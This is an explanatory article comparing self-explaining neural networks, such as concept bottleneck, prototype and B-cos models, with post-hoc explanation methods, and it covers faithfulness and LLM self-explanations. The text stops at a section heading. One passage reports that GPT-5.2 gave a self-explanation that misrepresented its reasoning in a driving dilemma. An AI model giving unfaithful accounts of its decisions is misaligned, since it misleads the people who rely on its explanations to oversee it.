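# Self-explaining neural networks with multi-grained explanations, compared with post-hoc explanation of standard models

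## What built-in and post-hoc explanations are

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction by passing numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the weights, often millions or billions of them, and nobody can tell why the network made a prediction just by looking at them. To get an explanation, researchers can either train a network only to predict and then run a separate procedure to work out what mattered, or build the network so that it computes its prediction from quantities a person can understand.

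A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied after training to a standard model, which is trained only to predict and has no part designed to explain. The method leaves the model's predictions unchanged. For a photograph that the model labels "red-winged blackbird", the method might produce a heat map that is bright over the shoulder of the wing and dim over the reeds behind. A network with built-in explanations first computes scores for named properties, such as 0.95 for "black body", 0.90 for "red shoulder patch" and 0.10 for "curved beak". It then multiplies them by weights of 2, 3 and −1 and adds the results to get a score for the species: 1.9 + 2.7 − 0.1 = 4.5. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. A person who thinks the red patch is a trick of the light can set its score to zero and recompute the species score, which falls to 1.8. Researchers call this an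 intervention. It isn't possible with the heat map, because the standard model doesn't use the map to make its prediction.

A self-explaining neural network is designed to output, with each prediction, the quantities it computed the prediction from, in a form meant for people to understand. Papers also call such networks "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc" or "inherently interpretable". Some have a concept layer, in which each unit stands for one concept, a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. The network computes its prediction from these units. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) gives "wing color" as a typical unit in a concept bottleneck model, the simplest network of this type.

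Surveys define built-in explanation slightly differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) requires that the network produce the explanation together with the prediction and that the whole network be trainable by ordinary gradient methods. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring that the readable components be part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output. The difference matters for a network with an explanation head, a part trained with the rest that outputs an explanation in a fixed form. If the head is a side branch, it produces an explanation together with the prediction but has no influence on the prediction. Gao and colleagues do allow hybrids, in which some information bypasses the concepts to preserve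 accuracy, and accept that the explanation then covers only part of the computation.

Ji and colleagues sort the designs by the form the explanation takes. Concept networks work like the blackbird example. Prototype networks compare the input with representative cases learned in training, and rule networks pass it through logical rules. Attribution networks give each input part or concept a number for its share in the output, typically by computing

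$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,x_i + \phi_0$$

with coefficients $\alpha_i$ that the network works out afresh for every input. Left unconstrained, such coefficients can pick up spurious correlations, so much of the work in this family goes into constraining them. (A further family builds its layers from explicit mathematical functions.) The families overlap a good deal. The blackbird network uses concepts, and its last step is an attribution.

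### How the main post-hoc methods work

Gradient maps are the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score $S_c$ that an image classifier gives to class $c$ and computed its derivative with respect to every pixel of a photograph $I_0$:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. The map shows each pixel's largest absolute derivative across the colour channels, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. But a derivative describes only the slope at the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$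 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the network's only input no credit for the output.

Their remedy is integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the one-variable network now gives an attribution of 1, the whole change. In general the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough to compute them. A person still has to choose the baseline, and the choice affects the attributions. If the baseline is a black image, a pure black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets an attribution of exactly zero, even when it is part of the object being classified, such as a blackbird.

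LIME needs no access to the inside of the network at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a photograph into patches of similar pixels, grey out random sets of patches, and record the network's output for each altered photograph. They then fit a small linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the network, $z$ an altered photograph, $z'$ the list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain, and $\pi_x$ a weight that favours photographs close to the original. At most $K$ coefficients may differ from zero, and those coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues are open about the limits. No selection of patches can explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", and no linear model fits well where the network bends sharply even near the input. *Why Should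 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling itself brings uncertainty into the explanation.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. They write $f(S)$ for the output expected when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and give feature $i$ the average change from adding it, over all the orders in which features could arrive:

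$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice people approximate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, runs a regression like LIME's with a particular set of weights, and usually assumes that the features are independent. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both based on axioms, but they can give different results. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

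Concept directions are defined in the network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, rather than in the input. To find the direction for stripes using the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and some random photographs, records one layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $c$ at right angles to the dividing plane is the concept activation vector. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) define the accompanying TCAV score as the fraction of a class's training images whose class score rises when the activations move slightly along $c$. A concept counts as related to the class only if its TCAV score differs significantly from the scores of randomly assembled "concepts".

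Probes are a related method, common in language research. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic approach, which is to train a classifier to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Lee and colleagues point out that the model may not use it, because the probe can rely on a mere correlation between the activations and the property.

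Sparse autoencoders do not need a predefined list of concepts. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. A small second network takes an activation vector $h$ from one layer of a frozen language model, expands it into a much longer code $z = f(W_e h + b_e)$, and reconstructs the original as $\hat h = g(W_d z + b_d)$. Training penalises reconstruction error and forces most entries of $z$ to be zero. Someone then looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and tries to name it. *Position* (2025) calls an entry interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and many entries may not meet that standard. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that its features score higher on automated interpretability than those of comparable methods. Gao and colleagues object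 that $\hat h$ only approximates $h$, so the reconstruction omits part of what the model computes with.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes. A heat map over a bird's wing is plausible because a birdwatcher would look there too, but that is weak evidence about what the network computes. Researchers test faithfulness by checking whether the explanation predicts the effect of changes to the input or the concepts. In a deletion test of the heat map, they grey out the highlighted area and see whether the network's score falls, or grey out everything else and see whether the score stays about the same.

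It is easy to produce explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator attached to a classifier. The generator is trained to imitate explanations that people wrote, and nothing ties its text to the classifier's computation. They also construct a fake heat map for text that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the maps that look sensible and make better decisions, although none of the maps shows how the model reached its prediction. Better decisions by users therefore don't show that an explanation is faithful. People's ratings don't show it either, since anyone able to judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model. Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation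 may be the worst kind to give a judge who is reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs checking, even for self-explaining networks. Gao and colleagues are more optimistic in their survey, arguing that post-hoc methods inherently rely on approximations, whereas a component on the computation path is part of what it explains. A score on the path can affect the output, but its effect may not be as large as the displayed number suggests. Its label may also be inaccurate, because a score called "red shoulder patch" may carry other useful information as well (leakage). Many language models, for example, use attention weights directly to mix information from different words. Researchers long read these weights as built-in explanations, until several studies found them a poor guide to which words mattered.

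Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find a case where it is wrong. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### Explanations that language models write about themselves

When asked why it called the bird a red-winged blackbird, a chatbot will write a fluent paragraph about shoulder patches. Papers call this a self-explanation, a term easily confused with self-explaining networks. But the paragraph is more output text, and no part of the architecture computes the label from the reasons listed. Even when the model writes its reasons first, so that the label depends on the text in some way, the architecture doesn't ensure that the label depends on what the text means.

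Such text can still carry information, and the findings from 2026 are mixed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models answer questions built from tabular data, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then had to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without sight of the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

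$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain from a model's own explanations ranged from 11% to 37%, or roughly 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations from a different model that gave the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight into four men in a driving dilemma, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

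In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) found less favorable results on a narrower task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They asked three models, on ten datasets, to score the importance of each field or word and to name a change that would flip the answer. The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Post-hoc methods did significantly better but required a prohibitive amount of computation, because each explanation takes many calls to the model. A hybrid that uses the self-explanation to decide which changes to try first came close to post-hoc quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

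The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Mayne and colleagues test whether the text of an explanation helps an observer at all, while Teofili and colleagues test whether the numbers in it identify the features that matter. An explanation that closes a quarter of the gap passes the first test but can easily fail the second. Mayne and colleagues also compared self-explanations with explanations from other language models, so their study does not show that self-explanations beat methods like LIME.

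### Levels of explanation

Explanations of the same prediction also differ in level. They can refer to input parts of different sizes, such as a pixel, a patch or a whole object, or a word or a whole field. In an illustration by Teofili and colleagues that compares two camera records, the word "D850" scores 0.8 while the field containing it, "Nikon D850", scores 0.6, so scores at one size do not simply add up to scores at another. Explanations can also use concepts that differ in abstraction, from "red shoulder patch" through "wing colour" to "plumage", and some networks arrange these concepts in a hierarchy.

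Explanations also differ in how much of the network they interpret. Lee and colleagues describe methods that interpret a whole layer and methods that interpret one unit, for example by measuring how much the region that activates it overlaps with a hand-drawn outline of a bird's head. The choice affects the explanation, since work they review found that a combination of units represents a concept better than any single unit does. An explanation can also cover a single case or a whole data set. LIME explains one photograph, while a TCAV score describes all the training photographs of a class. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter near one input may not matter in general, and vice versa.

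A multi-grained explanation accounts for one prediction at more than one level, for instance by its words, its concepts and the training examples behind it. The reason to use several levels is that each leaves some questions open. A heat map can show that the shoulder mattered, but not whether its colour, outline or texture did. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment with photographs of objects, such as a cab, that had the object's name printed underneath. Some models relied on the caption and others on the object. Fifty people were asked to tell which was which from heat maps, and 52% got it right, which is close to chance. With TCAV scores, they almost always succeeded. This is a bad result for heat maps, because the caption and object were in different places and location is the one thing a heat map shows. However, the study was small and was run by the people who proposed TCAV.

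Concept scores are also incomplete. A score of 0.90 for "red shoulder patch" does not show which pixels produced it, and a list of relevant concepts may still omit the decisive one. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that answers yes when an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the model's answer.

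Explaining a single prediction doesn't show whether the model generally behaves that way. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. A count over the training set showed that this wasn't a fluke of one post, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

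## How a concept layer becomes part of the calculation

A linear regression is easy to explain because it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It is also far too simple to recognise a bird in a photograph. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the sum but let neural networks supply its parts. In their design, which they call a self-explaining neural network (SENN), one network turns the input $x$ into a small number of concept scores $h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)$. Another network looks at the same input and works out a weight $\theta_i(x)$ for each score. The output is

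$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

and the explanation is the list of scores and weights. A classifier has a separate set of weights for each class.

Suppose the concept scores for a photograph are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and the weights are 2.0, −1.5 and 1.0. The contributions are then 1.8, −0.3 and 0.7, and the output is 2.2. The explanation attributes 1.8 of that to the first concept. Setting its score to 0 and adding up again gives 0.4, which is lower by exactly 1.8. Removing a feature from a standard model is less direct, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out, because someone has to simulate its absence, for example by painting pixels black.

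### What the stability penalty is for

Summing weighted concept scores doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends much on the concepts. The weights come from a deep network that sees the whole input, so that network could do all the classifying while the concept scores hardly vary. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

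Suppose a model has a single input $x$, with concept score $h(x) = x$ and weight $\theta(x) = x$. At $x = 3$, the weight is 3 and the output, their product, is 9. A reader who treats the weight as a linear regression coefficient would expect raising $x$ by 0.1 to add 0.3 to the output. It actually adds 0.61, because the weight rises too.

To discourage this, training adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \bigl\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x)\bigr\|$$

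$J_x^h$ holds the derivatives of the concept scores with respect to the input. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ is how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and $\theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x)$ is how it would respond if the weights stayed fixed. Their difference is the part of the response that comes from changes in the weights. In the toy case it is $|6 - 3| = 3$. When the penalty is small, the model behaves like a linear regression on its concepts near each input, and similar inputs get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrate this with two people in a data set on reoffending risk whose records differ only in race. The model trained with the penalty explained the two predictions more consistently than the model trained without it. Weighting the penalty too heavily can reduce accuracy.

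The penalty covers only small changes, and it encourages stable weights during training without guaranteeing them. If someone edits the photograph so that the first concept disappears, both networks run again and the weights may change. If the third weight rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the output would be 0.75 instead of 0.4. So the explanation gives the exact effect of editing a score inside the model, but only an estimate of the effect of editing the photograph.

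SENN can also learn its concepts without labels. A decoder network tries to rebuild the input from the concept scores, which forces the scores to retain information about it, and a sparsity term encourages the model to describe each input with few concepts. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the classification error, $\mathcal{L}_h$ the reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance. The concepts have no names at this point. A person has to look at the training examples with the highest scores and guess what they share. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s. On small colour photographs, the concepts were largely dominant colours and patterns such as stripes, and the explanation of a deer that the model had mistaken for a ship showed a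 blue background counting against "deer". That is useful for finding the mistake, but a user who wants to correct "Concept 3" has no way of knowing what its score ought to be.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from concepts that experts already use. Every training example has an input $x$, a set of concept labels $c$ and a final label $y$. A network $g$ predicts the concepts from the input, and a second, usually much smaller network $f$ predicts the final label from the concepts alone, so the prediction is

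$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

A designer can turn almost any standard network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. Koh and colleagues did this to grade osteoarthritis in knee x-rays, using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also did it to identify 200 bird species in the CUB collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The concept labels are necessary only in training, because afterwards the model predicts the concepts itself.

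Unlike SENN, a bottleneck model uses the same $f$ for every input. For the birds, $f$ is a single linear layer, so it computes the same kind of weighted sum that gave 2.2, but with weights that don't depend on the photograph. For the x-rays, $f$ is a small three-layer network. The concept scores still completely determine the grade, but they have no fixed weights to display, so finding out how much a bone spur mattered means changing its score and running $f$ again.

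Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. Write $L_Y$ for the error on the final label and $L_{C_j}$ for the error on concept $j$. Independent training fits each part to the true labels without reference to the other:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\bigr), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\bigl(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, then trains $f$ on the concepts that $\hat g$ predicts, mistakes included:

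$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\bigl(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count in training. As it approaches zero, the model becomes a standard one with a narrow layer. As it grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, the model can adjust its concept scores to make the final prediction more accurate, but the scores may then drift away from their labels.

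### How an intervention is done

For the x-rays, an intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the true one and recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues took the true values from the data set, rather than from a radiologist working with the model, and corrected the concepts in an order fixed beforehand. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

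Correcting concepts takes more care with the birds, because the layer in the sequential and joint models passes raw scores to $f$ rather than probabilities, and no obvious score means "yes". Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for a concept that is present and to the 5th percentile for one that is absent. They also change related concepts together, because a person who says that the wing is black also implies that it isn't red. Accuracy improved substantially, although this took corrections to several groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic. They had replaced the noisy attribute labels for each bird with the attributes that most photographs of its species showed, so each correction supplied the typical attribute of the right species.

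How well interventions work depends on how the model was trained. With all ten x-ray concepts corrected, the independent model did best, presumably because its $f$ had learned from true labels. With no corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, correcting the x-ray concepts slightly *increased* the error, because $f$ had learned to use concept scores that encoded something other than the concepts. X-ray interventions were also less effective with a linear $f$ than with a three-layer one, even though the models had been about equally accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

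An intervention changes a number in the model, not the patient's knee. Correcting the swelling score could improve the prediction even if swelling predicts arthritis without causing it.

### Replacing hand-made labels

The obvious drawback is that someone has to label the concepts. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid labelling the training set by starting from a network that is already trained. They freeze everything up to a late layer, the backbone, and find a direction in its activations for each concept, using the concept activation vectors described earlier. Fifty pairs of images with and without the concept are enough, and the images can come from a different data set. If $b(x)$ is the backbone's activation vector and $v_i$ the direction for concept $i$, the concept's score is

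$$s_i(x) = \frac{\langle b(x), v_i\rangle}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

A new linear layer then predicts the class from these concept scores, trained with a penalty that drives many of its weights to zero. The name "post-hoc bottleneck" is a little misleading, because the method produces a new model that makes its own predictions, and the explanations describe that model rather than the original.

Even the fifty pairs are unnecessary if a vision-language model can supply the concept directions. CLIP, the usual choice, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which give an image and a matching description similar vectors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the text encoder's vector for the word "stripes" as the direction for that concept. They get their list of words from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "cats have whiskers". This method works only when the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, because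 the image and text vectors must be in the same space.

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove that restriction. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the features that help to recognise each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then discard concepts longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates and concepts too similar to a class name, since a concept called "blackbird" would predict blackbirds perfectly without explaining the prediction. They also discard concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images.

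CLIP next scores every training image against every remaining concept, and these scores take the place of human labels. A new layer on top of the frozen backbone learns to reproduce them. For concept $i$, let $q_i$ be the layer's scores over all the training images and $p_i$ CLIP's scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{q_i^3 \cdot p_i^3}{\|q_i^3\|\,\|p_i^3\|}$$

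where cubing each entry gives more influence to the images that show the concept most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out images. A final linear layer predicts the class, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class so that a person can read them. The bird model ended up with 211 concepts, and the one for ImageNet, a benchmark with over a million training photographs, had 4,505.

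The method has since been used in medicine. For x-rays of collapsed lungs, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to propose the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on chest x-rays to score them. It then splits each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. Nobody has to annotate the images, but a concept counts as "present" only because its score falls in the higher cluster.

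That is the main thing these methods give up. With hand-made labels, the meaning of a concept score rests on human judgement. Without them, it rests on CLIP or on images from somewhere else. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanoma. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, work out when wrong labels do harm. If $\tilde c(x)$ are the machine-made labels and $c^*(x)$ the true ones, a concept layer of the usual kind still learns the right concepts as long as

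$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes b(x)\bigr] = 0$$

The labelling errors must be uncorrelated with the backbone's activations. Random errors average out, but systematic ones, such as labelling every stretch of water "boat", become part of the concept.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept layers on synthetic images of coloured shapes, where they knew the true concepts. After training on labels with 25% random errors, a label-free bottleneck still got 98% of the concepts right, but with labels from CLIP it got 56%. When the concept examples were borrowed from very different-looking images, it got 98% right on the borrowed images and 77% on the target images. The classifiers on top of these poor concept layers were still almost perfect, because the last layer had learned to use whatever information the scores contained. Good predictions are therefore no evidence of good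 concepts. The drop to 56% may well overstate the problem for birds, since geometric shapes on a white background are very different from the photographs CLIP learned from.

Some recent designs do not use CLIP. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) proposes using a language model to identify, from captions, which images contain a concept, then computing concept activation vectors from those images. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) convert frozen image classifiers without CLIP or concept labels, and derive the final linear layer without supervision. They applied the method to more than 40 classifiers. Without concept labels, however, it is harder to check whether a score means what its name suggests.

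### Adding capacity

A short list of concepts may simply leave out something the task needs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues deal with this by adding a second predictor $r$ that works directly from the backbone:

$$\hat y = f(s(x)) + r(b(x))$$

They train the concept part first and freeze it, so that $r$ learns only to make up for what the concepts miss. In their tests $r$ contributed mainly where the concept part was wrong, though they concede that it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate. If $r$ adds 1.5 to the 2.2 in the example, the output is 3.7, and the concepts don't explain the extra 1.5. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes such a shortcut as reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck. The shortcut also undermines interventions, since, as Koh and colleagues had already noted, nobody can cleanly change one concept when a side channel may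 be carrying information about it. For example, setting "red shoulder patch" to zero doesn't stop $r$ from responding to the red pixels.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts instead. For each concept their network computes two vectors from the image, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and from the pair a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The final layer receives the mixture

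$$\hat c_i = p_i\,c_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\,c_i^-$$

Training minimises the sum of the classification error and the concept error, as in a joint bottleneck. A person can intervene by changing a concept's predicted probability. If the network gives a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that it is present, setting $p_i = 1$ replaces the mixture with $c_i^+$ alone. Training prepares the network for such changes by replacing each predicted probability with the concept's true label 25% of the time, at random, which made interventions noticeably more effective. Interventions had little effect on a rival design that only added unlabelled units next to the concept scores.

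The displayed probability no longer determines how much a concept contributes. In an ordinary bottleneck with a linear last layer, "black wings" contributes the same amount for any two photographs that score 0.9 on it. In a concept embedding model, the vectors differ from photograph to photograph, so the contributions can differ too. Setting $p_i$ to zero doesn't remove the concept either, because it brings in $c_i^-$, which also comes from the image. A reader who sees only the probabilities therefore can't do the calculation that took the output from 2.2 to 0.4.

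The vectors carry more information than their labels indicate. Those for "has white wings" formed one cluster for birds with white wings and one for birds without, and within each cluster birds of the same species lay close together. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of the bird attributes, a linear classifier could predict the remaining attributes from its vectors with 94% accuracy. They count this richer representation as a strength, but it is more of a worry for someone reading the explanation, because a unit named "white wings" also passes on information about the species. Such leakage can arise in ordinary concept scores too, but a vector has more room for it. The extra information may also be why the model tolerates a few wrong interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector still holds information useful for the task.

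### Similarity to training patches

Prototype networks need no concept names at all. The best-known is ProtoPNet, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*. Its convolutional layers turn a bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each standing for a patch of the image. The network also stores ten prototypes for every species, which are vectors of the same length. For prototype $p_j$ it finds the most similar patch $z$ and computes

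$$g_j = \max_{z}\,\log\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is large when some patch almost coincides with the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A final layer multiplies the similarity scores by class weights and adds them up, which is the same weighted sum as before with similarities in place of concepts.

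Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and prototypes so that each image has a patch close to some prototype of its own species, and its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The final-layer weights stay fixed during this stage, initially at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species. The prototype and that patch are then the same vector, so the network can show a real piece of a photograph as its explanation. The third stage tunes the final-layer weights.

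The explanation is then that this part of the bird looks like that part of a training bird, and the prediction uses that similarity. But the explanation doesn't specify how the parts look alike. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, address this by showing several training patches for each prototype, so a viewer might notice that they all share a shade of blue. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) goes further by adding a separate explanation of the prototypes ProtoPNet has learned.

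### The step from pixels to concepts

All of these designs make the last part of the calculation readable but leave the earlier part unchanged. In the models of Koh and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier finds the concepts, ResNet-18 for x-rays and Inception-v3 for birds. ProtoPNet's grid of vectors comes from similar standard layers. The explanation shows exactly how a score of 0.9 affected the output, but not how the pixels produced that score.

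A concept score can therefore be based on the wrong evidence. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of scene in training and shuffling the scenes for the test. The bottleneck models trained on these images got about 7% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for models trained and tested on the ordinary photographs. The comparison is rough because the training images differed, but it suggests that some of the scores for wings and beaks partly depended on the scenery, which the scores alone would not reveal.

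B-cos networks take a different route and make the whole calculation, from pixels to output, collapse into one weighted sum. An ordinary unit computes the product $w^\top x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x, w)$, where the cosine measures how closely the weights and the input point in the same direction. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of the weight vector at 1, written $\hat w$, and raise the cosine to a power $B$:

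$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\,|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B}\,\text{sgn}(\cos(x, \hat w)) = |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear unit times a factor that depends on the input. For a given input, each layer is therefore a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single one:

$$f(x) = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x$$

A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times the matching entry of $W_{1\to L}(x)$, summed over the colour channels. The contributions of all pixels add up exactly to the network's output before the final bias. To get this property from a standard architecture, Böhle and colleagues replace its linear units with B-cos units and remove the other non-linear functions and batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers. Each unit passes on the larger of two B-cos values. They also encode every pixel as $[r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g,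 1-b]$, so that a black pixel is no longer all zeros and can contribute. A follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), extends the approach to transformers.

Many standard networks also reduce to a single linear map for each input, as Böhle and colleagues note, and so give an exact sum, but the map usually looks like noise to a person. The power $B$ is meant to make the map recognisable. With $B = 2$, a unit whose weights have a cosine of 0.5 with the input produces only a quarter of its maximum output, where a linear unit would produce half. A unit can produce a large output only when its weights line up with the input, and training increases the output for the correct class. The weights therefore come to resemble the patterns that identify the class, and the rows of $W_{1\to L}(x)$ show recognisable parts of the object.

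The B-cos explanation is a coloured map of the input, without named concepts such as "red shoulder patch" that a person could correct. The matrix behind the map is computed separately for each input, as SENN's weights are, and B-cos training has no penalty to keep it stable. If someone greys out the bird's wing, the network computes a new matrix, so the output may not fall by the amount the old map assigned to the wing.

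## Explaining one output by its inputs, concepts and training examples

Most designs described so far explain a prediction in a single form, such as concept scores, similar patches or a coloured map. Two architectures for text combine several forms. SelfExplain adds two explanation heads to an ordinary sentence classifier, one that scores the phrases in the sentence and one that finds related phrases in the training set. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, gives three lists for each passage it generates: the words in the prompt that mattered, the concepts that contributed, and similar passages from its training data.

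### Phrases from the sentence and from the training set

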